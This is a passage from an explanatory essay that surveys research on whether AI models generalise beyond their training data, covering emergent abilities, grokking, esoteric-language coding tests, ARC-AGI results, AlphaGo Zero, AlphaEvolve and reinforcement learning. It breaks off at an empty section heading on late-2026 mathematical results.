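Companies rarely publish the training data for their leading models. Voigt and colleagues point out that without this data, nobody can measure how far a test problem is from the nearest training example. They cite research that found severe overlap between training data and two popular coding tests, which inflates the scores.

Some tests use only problems published after a model's training ended. This rules out exact copies, but a new problem may be an old one with the names changed, and only someone with access to the training data could check. Tests that use an invented programming language have the same weakness, because the language may resemble a real one. Companies also use private practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which makes overlap harder to check because outsiders don't know what those tasks cover either.

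When a model's training data is secret, outsiders can't check whether it contained something close to the answer, so sceptics and enthusiasts can each assume what suits their case. Voigt and colleagues suspect that models score above 90% on modern coding tests because an internet-sized training set contains something similar to almost any test problem. That is plausible, but by their own argument they can't verify it for a commercial model. They therefore trained small models on millions of short arithmetic programs, so that they knew every training example. These models coped with unfamiliar behaviour but did about 30% worse when the program needed an unfamiliar structure. Experiments like this give clear answers, but the models are far smaller than the ones people argue about.

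### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) avoids the question of distance by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how much generalisation the tasks demand. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and end up playing a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though both have the same skill.

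On this view, a system that has seen almost everything gets little credit for doing almost everything well. Its exam results can't show whether it is intelligent, because enough experience can produce high skill with hardly any generalisation. The only informative tests use tasks that its experience didn't prepare it for, so Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people but hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle and not general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's idea, offers a reasonable compromise, which is that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.

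Skill may be enough for an intelligence explosion, even if it is learned inefficiently. A program that needed 20 million hands to reach a given level of skill wins as many games as one that needed 20, and a company with enough computing power can supply the hands. Inefficient learning is a problem where experience is scarce. An AI researcher can run a small coding test millions of times, but a company completes only a few of its largest training runs in a year, so a system that needed thousands of them would never develop good judgement. If Chollet is right about current models, their weakness should show up mostly in the parts of AI research that depend on slow and expensive experiments.

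### Two meanings of "emergent"

People who think models go beyond their training data often point to "emergent abilities", a term with two meanings. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers use the word for any ability that models weren't explicitly trained to have, such as reasoning by analogy.

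Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the first kind. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. On a test of telling apart the senses of a word, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same design, later did better than chance without the changes they had proposed.

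In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
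|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column shows that the model improves steadily. But if only complete answers are scored, its score stays near zero and then jumps. At 50% accuracy per token, the model would probably get none of the questions right on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes. When they scored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, both of which are all-or-nothing. They also created "emergence" in simple image networks by choosing a strict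 enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, reporting that the underlying penalty improved smoothly on six of their tasks while the scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, and later work supports that view.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the average pretraining penalty fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they rescored the two sets of exam questions with the measures Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, which give credit for every small rise in the probability of the right answer.

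Luck seems to explain much of what is still puzzling about sudden jumps in ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size, differing only in their random starting point, can split into a group that learns a task and a group that doesn't. The chance of learning the task rises gradually with model size, but someone who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump.

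In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside such models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs for each. In one task the model had to continue a repeated list of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed tiny for much of training, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, on average earlier in larger models, and never came in some of the smallest models. It coincided with a change in which earlier tokens the model drew on. When the researchers copied the new pattern into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. The models were tiny by current standards, but this is strong evidence that some jumps are real changes inside the model and not products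 of the scoring.

Average scores can hide these changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that if a model learns thousands of small things abruptly, each at a different moment, the average still looks smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a new mechanism inside the model.

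Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right, a jump still has a practical effect. An answer of 2,345 instead of 9,345 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 7,000, and a proof with one false step is invalid. The all-or-nothing score is what matters for work like this. The same applies to an AI agent on a long research task. If the task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, 99% reliability per step gives a 37% chance of success, and 99.9% gives 90%. Agents can catch and repair some mistakes, so the real effect is weaker, but a modest improvement could still turn a system that rarely finishes a project into one that usually does.

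Their reply also doesn't rule out emergence in the second sense, because an ability that nobody trained for can still develop smoothly. But emergence in either sense doesn't show that a model has gone beyond its training data. Nobody set out to teach GPT-3 to add, but the web text it was trained on contains many sums. It might have learned how to carry digits, which works for numbers of any length, or it might have combined sums it had seen. A sudden rise in its score is compatible with both.

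## Whether models learn rules that hold outside their examples

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule, such as carrying digits, or is only combining examples it has seen, by choosing cases where the two methods give different answers. They have tried this with clock arithmetic, unnamed cities, made-up word patterns and programming languages that almost nobody uses. Small models often learn the rule if their examples are varied enough, but many fail when a task needs a longer or unfamiliar structure. Larger models have failed such tests too, though some of their best-known failures disappeared during 2026.

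### Why prediction can take more skill than writing

The training task itself is one reason to expect more than imitation. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a post by Yudkowsky from April 2023, argues that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The page's author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists write up results they have already seen, but a model gets the lowest training penalty only if it can predict those results. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. So a model can keep lowering its penalty after it passes the ability of the people who wrote the text.

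Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied that we can infer little about what a trained model will do from what training would reward. Learning to factor the huge numbers used in encryption would lower a model's penalty for prediction errors, but nobody expects pretraining to produce that ability. The penalty is an average over trillions of tokens. If one token in ten million is a digit of some hidden prime factor, and guessing it adds a penalty of 2.3, then a model that learned to factor would reduce its average by 0.00000023. Slightly better grammar would reduce it much more. A model can therefore have low prediction error without being able to factor, which fits the proof by Reizinger and colleagues that a model can match its training distribution almost perfectly and still lack an ability that matters only in very rare cases.

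Yudkowsky answered that he only meant to rebut the claim that training on human text can't make a model any smarter than the text. His argument does rebut that claim, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model will become much smarter than the text.

Another commenter passed on an objection from Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers behind the convex hull result. LeCun argues that a model's text drifts away from the human writing it learned from, because each new token comes from the model rather than a person. For example, if a model annotating a chess game wrongly writes that the queen is gone, it continues as if that were true, and its notes make less and less sense. That was a fair description of many chatbots in 2023. But as another commenter pointed out, people also make mistakes mid-thought, then notice and fix them. Reasoning models now correct their own mistakes often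 enough that writing more usually improves their answers.

### Averaging out other people's mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained only to imitate chess players can play better than all of them. They trained small language models, with 50 million weights each, on games from Lichess. The training data consisted of lists of moves, without boards or rules. One model was trained only on players rated 1000 or below, another on players rated up to 1300, and a third on players rated up to 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

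The improvement comes from how the model picks its moves. Normally it chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, so it blunders about as often as its teachers. Lowering a setting called temperature makes it favor the moves it rates most likely. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 66%, 24% and 11%. Near zero, the model almost always plays its top choice. Zhang and colleagues proved that without this step, an imitator of equally represented experts can't do better than the best of them. Their chess models beat their teachers only at low temperatures.

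Always choosing the most popular move amounts to a majority vote. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

So the vote is right 78.4% of the time, although no adviser is right more than 70% of the time. With 11 such advisers it would be right 92% of the time.

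Voting helps only if the advisers make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook, they are wrong together, and the vote is still right only 70% of the time. On a trick question that each adviser gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its data. For the weaker groups, most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious damage. Those positions matter because, as in the three-adviser sum, beginners blunder in different ways but many of them see the same sensible move.

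Zhang and colleagues also proved that voting helps when each expert is good in one area and guesses in the others, since the random guesses cancel out and the specialist's answer wins. A language model trained on the writings of chemists, lawyers and plumbers could therefore be better overall than any of them. But voting can't pick out a good move that hardly anyone plays, so a model that improved only in this way would avoid experts' occasional mistakes while keeping the blind spots they share.

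### From memorised sums to a rule

An effect called grokking is the clearest case of a network that moves from memorising to following a rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it with small puzzles such as addition on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, adding 60 and 50 gives 110, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. In the original set-up, as *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes it, a small transformer trained on a random half of them and the researchers kept the other half for testing. Then:

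1. The network soon got every training sum right, but on the hidden sums it did no better than chance, which is about 1%. It had memorised a table.
2. Training continued long after there seemed to be nothing left to learn.
3. Accuracy on the hidden sums then rose from chance to perfect.

Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the internals of such a network in 2023 and worked out its method. Without being told anything about circles, the network had learned to turn each number into an angle, so that 60 becomes 60/97 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/97. Adding the angles gives one full turn and 13/97 of another. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, just as 97 hours bring the clock back to 0, so the network gets the remainder, 13, without dividing. It does this with several different multiples of the angle at once and picks the answer that fits them best.

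Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain why a network memorizes the training sums before it learns the rule. Early in training, the network behaves like a simpler learner that combines fixed features of its input and can't learn new ones. They proved that such a learner does badly on unseen sums unless it has trained on a constant fraction of all possible sums. Later the network starts to change the features themselves. It can then fit the training sums with small weights, and such solutions need far fewer examples to get unseen sums right. This agrees with the observation in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) that various ways of discouraging needlessly complicated solutions make grokking happen sooner.

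The delay isn't essential to learning the rule. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on only 1,882 of the 9,409 sums because, in its set-up, networks trained on a larger share learned the rule without a long delay.

Grokking refutes the idea that training by trial and error can only produce a lookup table, but it is much weaker evidence that networks can extrapolate. As *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out, this kind of dataset is a finite list of every possible case. The hidden sums are gaps in that list, and both numbers in a hidden sum have usually appeared many times in other sums during training. The network learns a separate code for each number from 0 to 96, so it cannot take 150 as an input.

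### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could work out a fact that its training examples only implied. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about places with meaningless names, such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. The five places stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each. The researchers added errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised, and left out every known city within 2,000 km of each place.

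The researchers then asked the model what country City 50337 was in and what people there ate. The model could often answer that the city was Paris, in France, without seeing any of the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. None of the training statements contained that answer. The model had combined thousands of distances from its training data with geography it had already learned.

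The method also worked to some degree on four other tasks. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could state whether a coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6, could write down the function, in this case "divide by three and round down", and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task tested on both. However, results were unreliable on complicated structures, and the models could not learn some functions at all.

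In the city experiment, the models estimated distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They did worse for cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden one, probably because they had trouble giving a number smaller than any in the examples. So the same model could name Paris as the hidden city and still misjudge the distances to its neighbours, which fell outside the range of its training data.

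Later models can draw further conclusions of this kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models described behaviour they had been trained to show, although no training example had described it. Both results matter for AI research, since much of science consists of finding a simple fact that explains many scattered measurements. But the model had already learned about Paris, and choosing among known cities is easier than thinking of an explanation that nobody has proposed.

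### What varied data does

Whether a network learns a rule seems to depend strongly on how varied its examples are. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks of about 90 million weights on a simple pattern game. After "moon sun moon, cup hat", the right continuation is "cup", because the third word repeats the first, and after "moon sun sun, cup hat", it is "hat", because the third word repeats the second. The experiment used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

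Li and Webb then added a shortcut that the networks could learn instead of the rule. In the most biased version, half of the words played only the first role and the other half played only the second. A network could therefore identify the pattern from the third word without comparing it with the others. At test time, they swapped the roles, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer but the rule was unchanged.

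Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 words memorised each word's role instead of learning the comparison. They scored almost perfectly on ordinary test cases but failed when the roles were reversed. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every word had kept to one role in training, presumably because learning one comparison is easier than memorising the roles of thousands of words. The small-vocabulary result is also an example of the reply to Yudkowsky, since near-perfect prediction didn't require the rule when a simpler shortcut was available.

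To test whether a network used the rule, the researchers replaced its internal signal for one pattern with its signal for the other. If the network uses the rule, its answer should change to match. With a vocabulary of 100 words, this worked 5% of the time when there were two patterns to learn and 95% of the time when there were ten. It hardly ever worked with only 200 training examples and always worked with 100,000 or more. The network's design made little difference, and even a plain network without the transformer's machinery for comparing words learned the rule. As in grokking, networks with small vocabularies that began with a statistical trick often switched to the rule with enough training.

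If this carries over to large models, the variety of internet text is a reason to expect them to learn general rules, at least for patterns that occur with many different contents. Li and Webb caution that nobody knows yet whether it does, and their networks learned only part of the mechanism that other researchers have found in large language models. Variety isn't always enough, either. Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, trained a model on sums of the form z = ax + by and gave it examples of new tasks in its prompt. More varied training helped, and the model could solve tasks it had partly learned, but it never extrapolated to entirely unseen ones.

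### Unfamiliar programs and longer tasks

Voigt and colleagues used their small models to measure how much performance drops when the examples become more or less common and, separately, how much it drops outside the examples' range. Their arithmetic programs were about seven million formulas, built from x with up to six operations such as +, ×, sin and log. A model received 1,000 inputs and their outputs from a hidden formula and had to write a formula that matched all of them.

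In one experiment, every kind of formula could appear in training, though some were more common than others. A model whose training set covered as many different behaviours as possible solved 30.5% of test problems drawn in the same way, but about 10% on two other mixtures of the same formulas. A model trained on a mixture that varied in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% of the problems in each of the three test sets. So a model's success rate can fall by two-thirds even on problems within the range of its training data.

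In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on the 80% of formulas closest to the centre of the range and tested them on the outer 20%. When they measured distance by what a formula does, the models solved 13.1% of problems on both sides of the boundary. On unfamiliar structures, success fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a loss of about 30%. With ten attempts per problem, it fell from 41.6% to 30.5%, a slightly smaller proportional loss. Larger models did better on both sides, but the gap between the two sides grew.

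Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers struggle to invent new structures. "Struggle" seems fair, although the models still kept about 70% of their success outside the range. These models had at most eight layers and wrote their answers directly. The experiment didn't test whether step-by-step reasoning would prevent the drop in success, which remains an open question.

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports a sharper failure. Its example is a network that learns the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds from 30 to 60. At a speed of 65, the network predicts too short a shot because its predictions flatten out at the edge of its training range.

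The researchers saw the same thing in language models given extra training. In one task, the model sees strings of ones and zeros and has to say whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones. A model trained on hidden sets of two to five positions was right 52.9% of the time on sets of six, where guessing gives 50%. In another task, the model had to work out a combination of two text operations from examples, such as interleaving a word with its reverse and then deleting the vowels. It was right on 19.8% of 200 new combinations. When the researchers let it reason step by step and took the most common of 16 answers, that rose to 30.2%.

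Their own method does better by starting from a familiar task and learning how to change it. For the cannon, it takes the known path at a speed of 60 and applies the effect of adding five to the speed. This raised the scores to 66.1% on the ones and zeros and 45.3% on the text operations, but somebody has to label how the training tasks relate to each other. Even when the researchers gave the model the right building blocks for each text problem, it got only 76% right, so part of the trouble was carrying out the steps rather than finding the rule.

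Longer reasoning has therefore helped with the text operations but not solved them, at least in the open Qwen and Mistral models that Ousherovitch and Wang used. Those models are well behind the current leaders. Tools would probably change the result on the ones-and-zeros test completely. There are only 28 possible hidden sets of six, and each example rules out about half of them, so a model that could write and run a few lines of code could try them all.

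Searching a short list of candidate rules would not fix every failure to extrapolate, because often nobody can list the candidates. Ousherovitch and Wang cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a system that predicts the paths of planets accurately but often fails to apply Newton's mechanics to other physics problems. The system had found a way to continue the paths without finding the law behind them, and searching a short list would find that law only if the list already included it.

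### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

The most striking reversal so far came from *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a test of leading models on 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a tape of numbers. Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions across a grid. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Public code in these languages is rare. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Python has about 340 times as many tagged projects as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

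On *EsoLang-Bench*, the best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any one language, and none solved a problem above the easiest level. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by less than one percentage point. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, while in Whitespace they rarely wrote a valid program at all. In March 2026, the benchmark's website reported that coding agents that could run their code in interpreters had solved at most 13.8% of the problems in any of the obscure languages. These results suggested that the models' programming skill consisted largely of familiarity with Python.

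Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested agents on the same problems in four of the five languages. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked, keep files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models in the original test, at the same reasoning setting, so its scores in Brainfuck show how much the conditions mattered:

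| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2.5% |
| Revise up to four times after seeing the errors | 6.2% |
| Work as an agent, but write all Brainfuck by hand | 36% |
| Work as an agent and write programs that produce Brainfuck | 98.8% |

The last row reflects a strategy that nobody had suggested to the agents. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, Claude could name positions on the tape and reuse pieces that worked, whereas in Brainfuck it had to keep track of everything implicitly. Python wasn't crucial, since GPT-5.4 did about equally well with generators written in JavaScript or Rust.

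The agents avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly by writing generators in a familiar one, as a human programmer would. But the generator still has to produce correct Brainfuck, so the agent must have a working grasp of how Brainfuck behaves. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 did far better as an agent than it had in the original test. The early scores mostly measured whether a model could write long, fragile code with little or no chance to test it.

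Tools make up for unfamiliarity only if the model is good enough to use them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems with the same tools. Sharma and colleagues found that allowing more test runs helped strong agents but left weak ones near zero. Describing the generator strategy in words didn't help the weaker models much either. Giving them a small library of working helper code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku only from 4 to 7.

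These results also weaken Howard's argument that when a model suddenly seems stupid, it has gone outside its training data. The same model can do very badly or almost perfectly on the same unfamiliar problems, depending on whether it can try things out.

### Current scores on ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to resist this kind of catching up. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

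According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. The best entry in the organisation's 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.

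These figures, from ARC Prize's *Results*, show what has happened since:

| Model and date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
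| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

As with the obscure languages, some of the improvement came from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the highest. When the software also preserved its earlier reasoning, the model scored over 96% at every setting and reached 99.9%.

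GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with little practice. ARC Prize had tested about 500 people and counted the moves they needed to finish each level. The model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used those rules to plan its moves. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

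This is strong evidence against the view that models can only retrieve solutions to problems they have seen. What produced the ability is less clear. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, but one is nearly helpless in the games and the other wins most of them, so skill at the grid puzzles doesn't necessarily carry over. The better players may have more general ability or better software around them, or their developers may have trained them on similar games. Outsiders can't tell while the training data is secret. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account everything a system has experienced, but the move count leaves out whatever came before the game. People start with a lifetime of experience and models with trillions of tokens of training data, so using fewer moves than people doesn't prove that a model learns as efficiently as they do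 overall.

ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed mechanics and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. The organisation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

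## Whether search and checkable answers produce new knowledge

A system can go beyond human data if it makes its own attempts at a task, checks them and learns from those that pass. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, because the check shows which attempts work. The method fails if the system never makes a good attempt, or if the check doesn't separate good attempts from bad ones.

### Go without human games

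Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, as Silver and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network looked at the board, gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Its weights started out random, so its first games were nonsense. The program then repeated four steps:

1. Before each move, it used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly or that were turning out well. This search usually found a better move than the network's first choice.
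2. It played whole games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go determined the winner.
3. The training algorithm adjusted the network to favour the moves that the search had chosen and to predict the actual winners.
4. The improved network guided the next round of search.

In effect, the network learned to guess immediately the moves that had previously taken a long search to find, and searching with the improved network then found even better moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a similar network on games between human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

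Search remained important even after training. A larger version reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone reached only 3,055. With that gap, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Its successor, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, it won 155 and lost 6. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were rare in human chess and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters got better at such puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the program had learned something people could use, rather than just calculating faster.

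Go suits this method unusually well because it has two advantages that most research lacks. Checking who won is perfectly accurate and takes almost no computation. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent of its own strength, so it avoids the problem of attempts that all fail or all pass.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, applies search to computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini, Google's language model, suggests changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. It keeps the best versions, along with some others for variety, and includes them when it prompts Gemini for more changes. The model's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from search.

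The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that also works for complex numbers. Other people soon pointed out that a method from 1970 needs only 46. But that method relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which isn't generally true of matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks within a larger matrix as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can. Whether 48 was a record therefore depends on whether the method has to work on blocks.

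On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for about 75% and beat it for about 20%.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. A new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of code used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models had suggested the changes, so this was a small amount of recursive self-improvement. If each round of improvement cut training time by 1%, halving it would take about 70 rounds.

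### Whether training adds abilities

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, so its skill must have come from training. Language models already have a great deal of knowledge before reinforcement learning, which might only make them use it more reliably.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models' performance on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any of a set number of attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made models more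 efficient but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt on every problem, while a trained model has a 50% chance on four-fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt, the base model solves 2% of the problems and the trained model solves 40%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% and the trained model solves 80%.

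The measure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Chance per attempt | Solved within 1,000 attempts | Solved within a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Saying that a proof is "already in the base model" means little in practice if the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. A base model gives almost every possible text a probability above zero, so in a sense it already contains every proof that will ever exist.

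Guessing can distort the measure too. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking at random gives a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 tries. But guessing alone doesn't explain Yue and colleagues' finding. They checked for it by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and for most of these problems they found at least one valid solution. The base models also caught up in coding, where it is hard to write a working program by luck.

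Other experiments found new abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

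*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment, using invented functions that alter a piece of text. The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't have met them before. The researchers taught the model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle longer chains than any it had practised. When it was instead trained to imitate correct solutions to the same problems, it hardly improved on longer chains. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't help with chains either. So the model learned to combine skills from being rewarded for correct answers, but only when the tasks required combining them.

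Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) partly reconciled these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. Reinforcement learning increased what a model could solve in 128 attempts when the tasks were slightly too hard for it. It didn't help when the model had already mastered the tasks, or when they were so far beyond its abilities that it had nothing to build on. This agrees with what developers told Barber and Denain about choosing tasks that a model solves only occasionally. It would also explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities, if their models mostly practised things they could already do.

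Training can have a large effect on long problems even if it only raises the probability of steps the model could already take. Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps, and a base model has a 10% chance of finding each one. It finds the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 50%, the model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. The base model could already find each step, but in practice nobody would have got the whole proof out of it.

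### The mathematical results of late 2026

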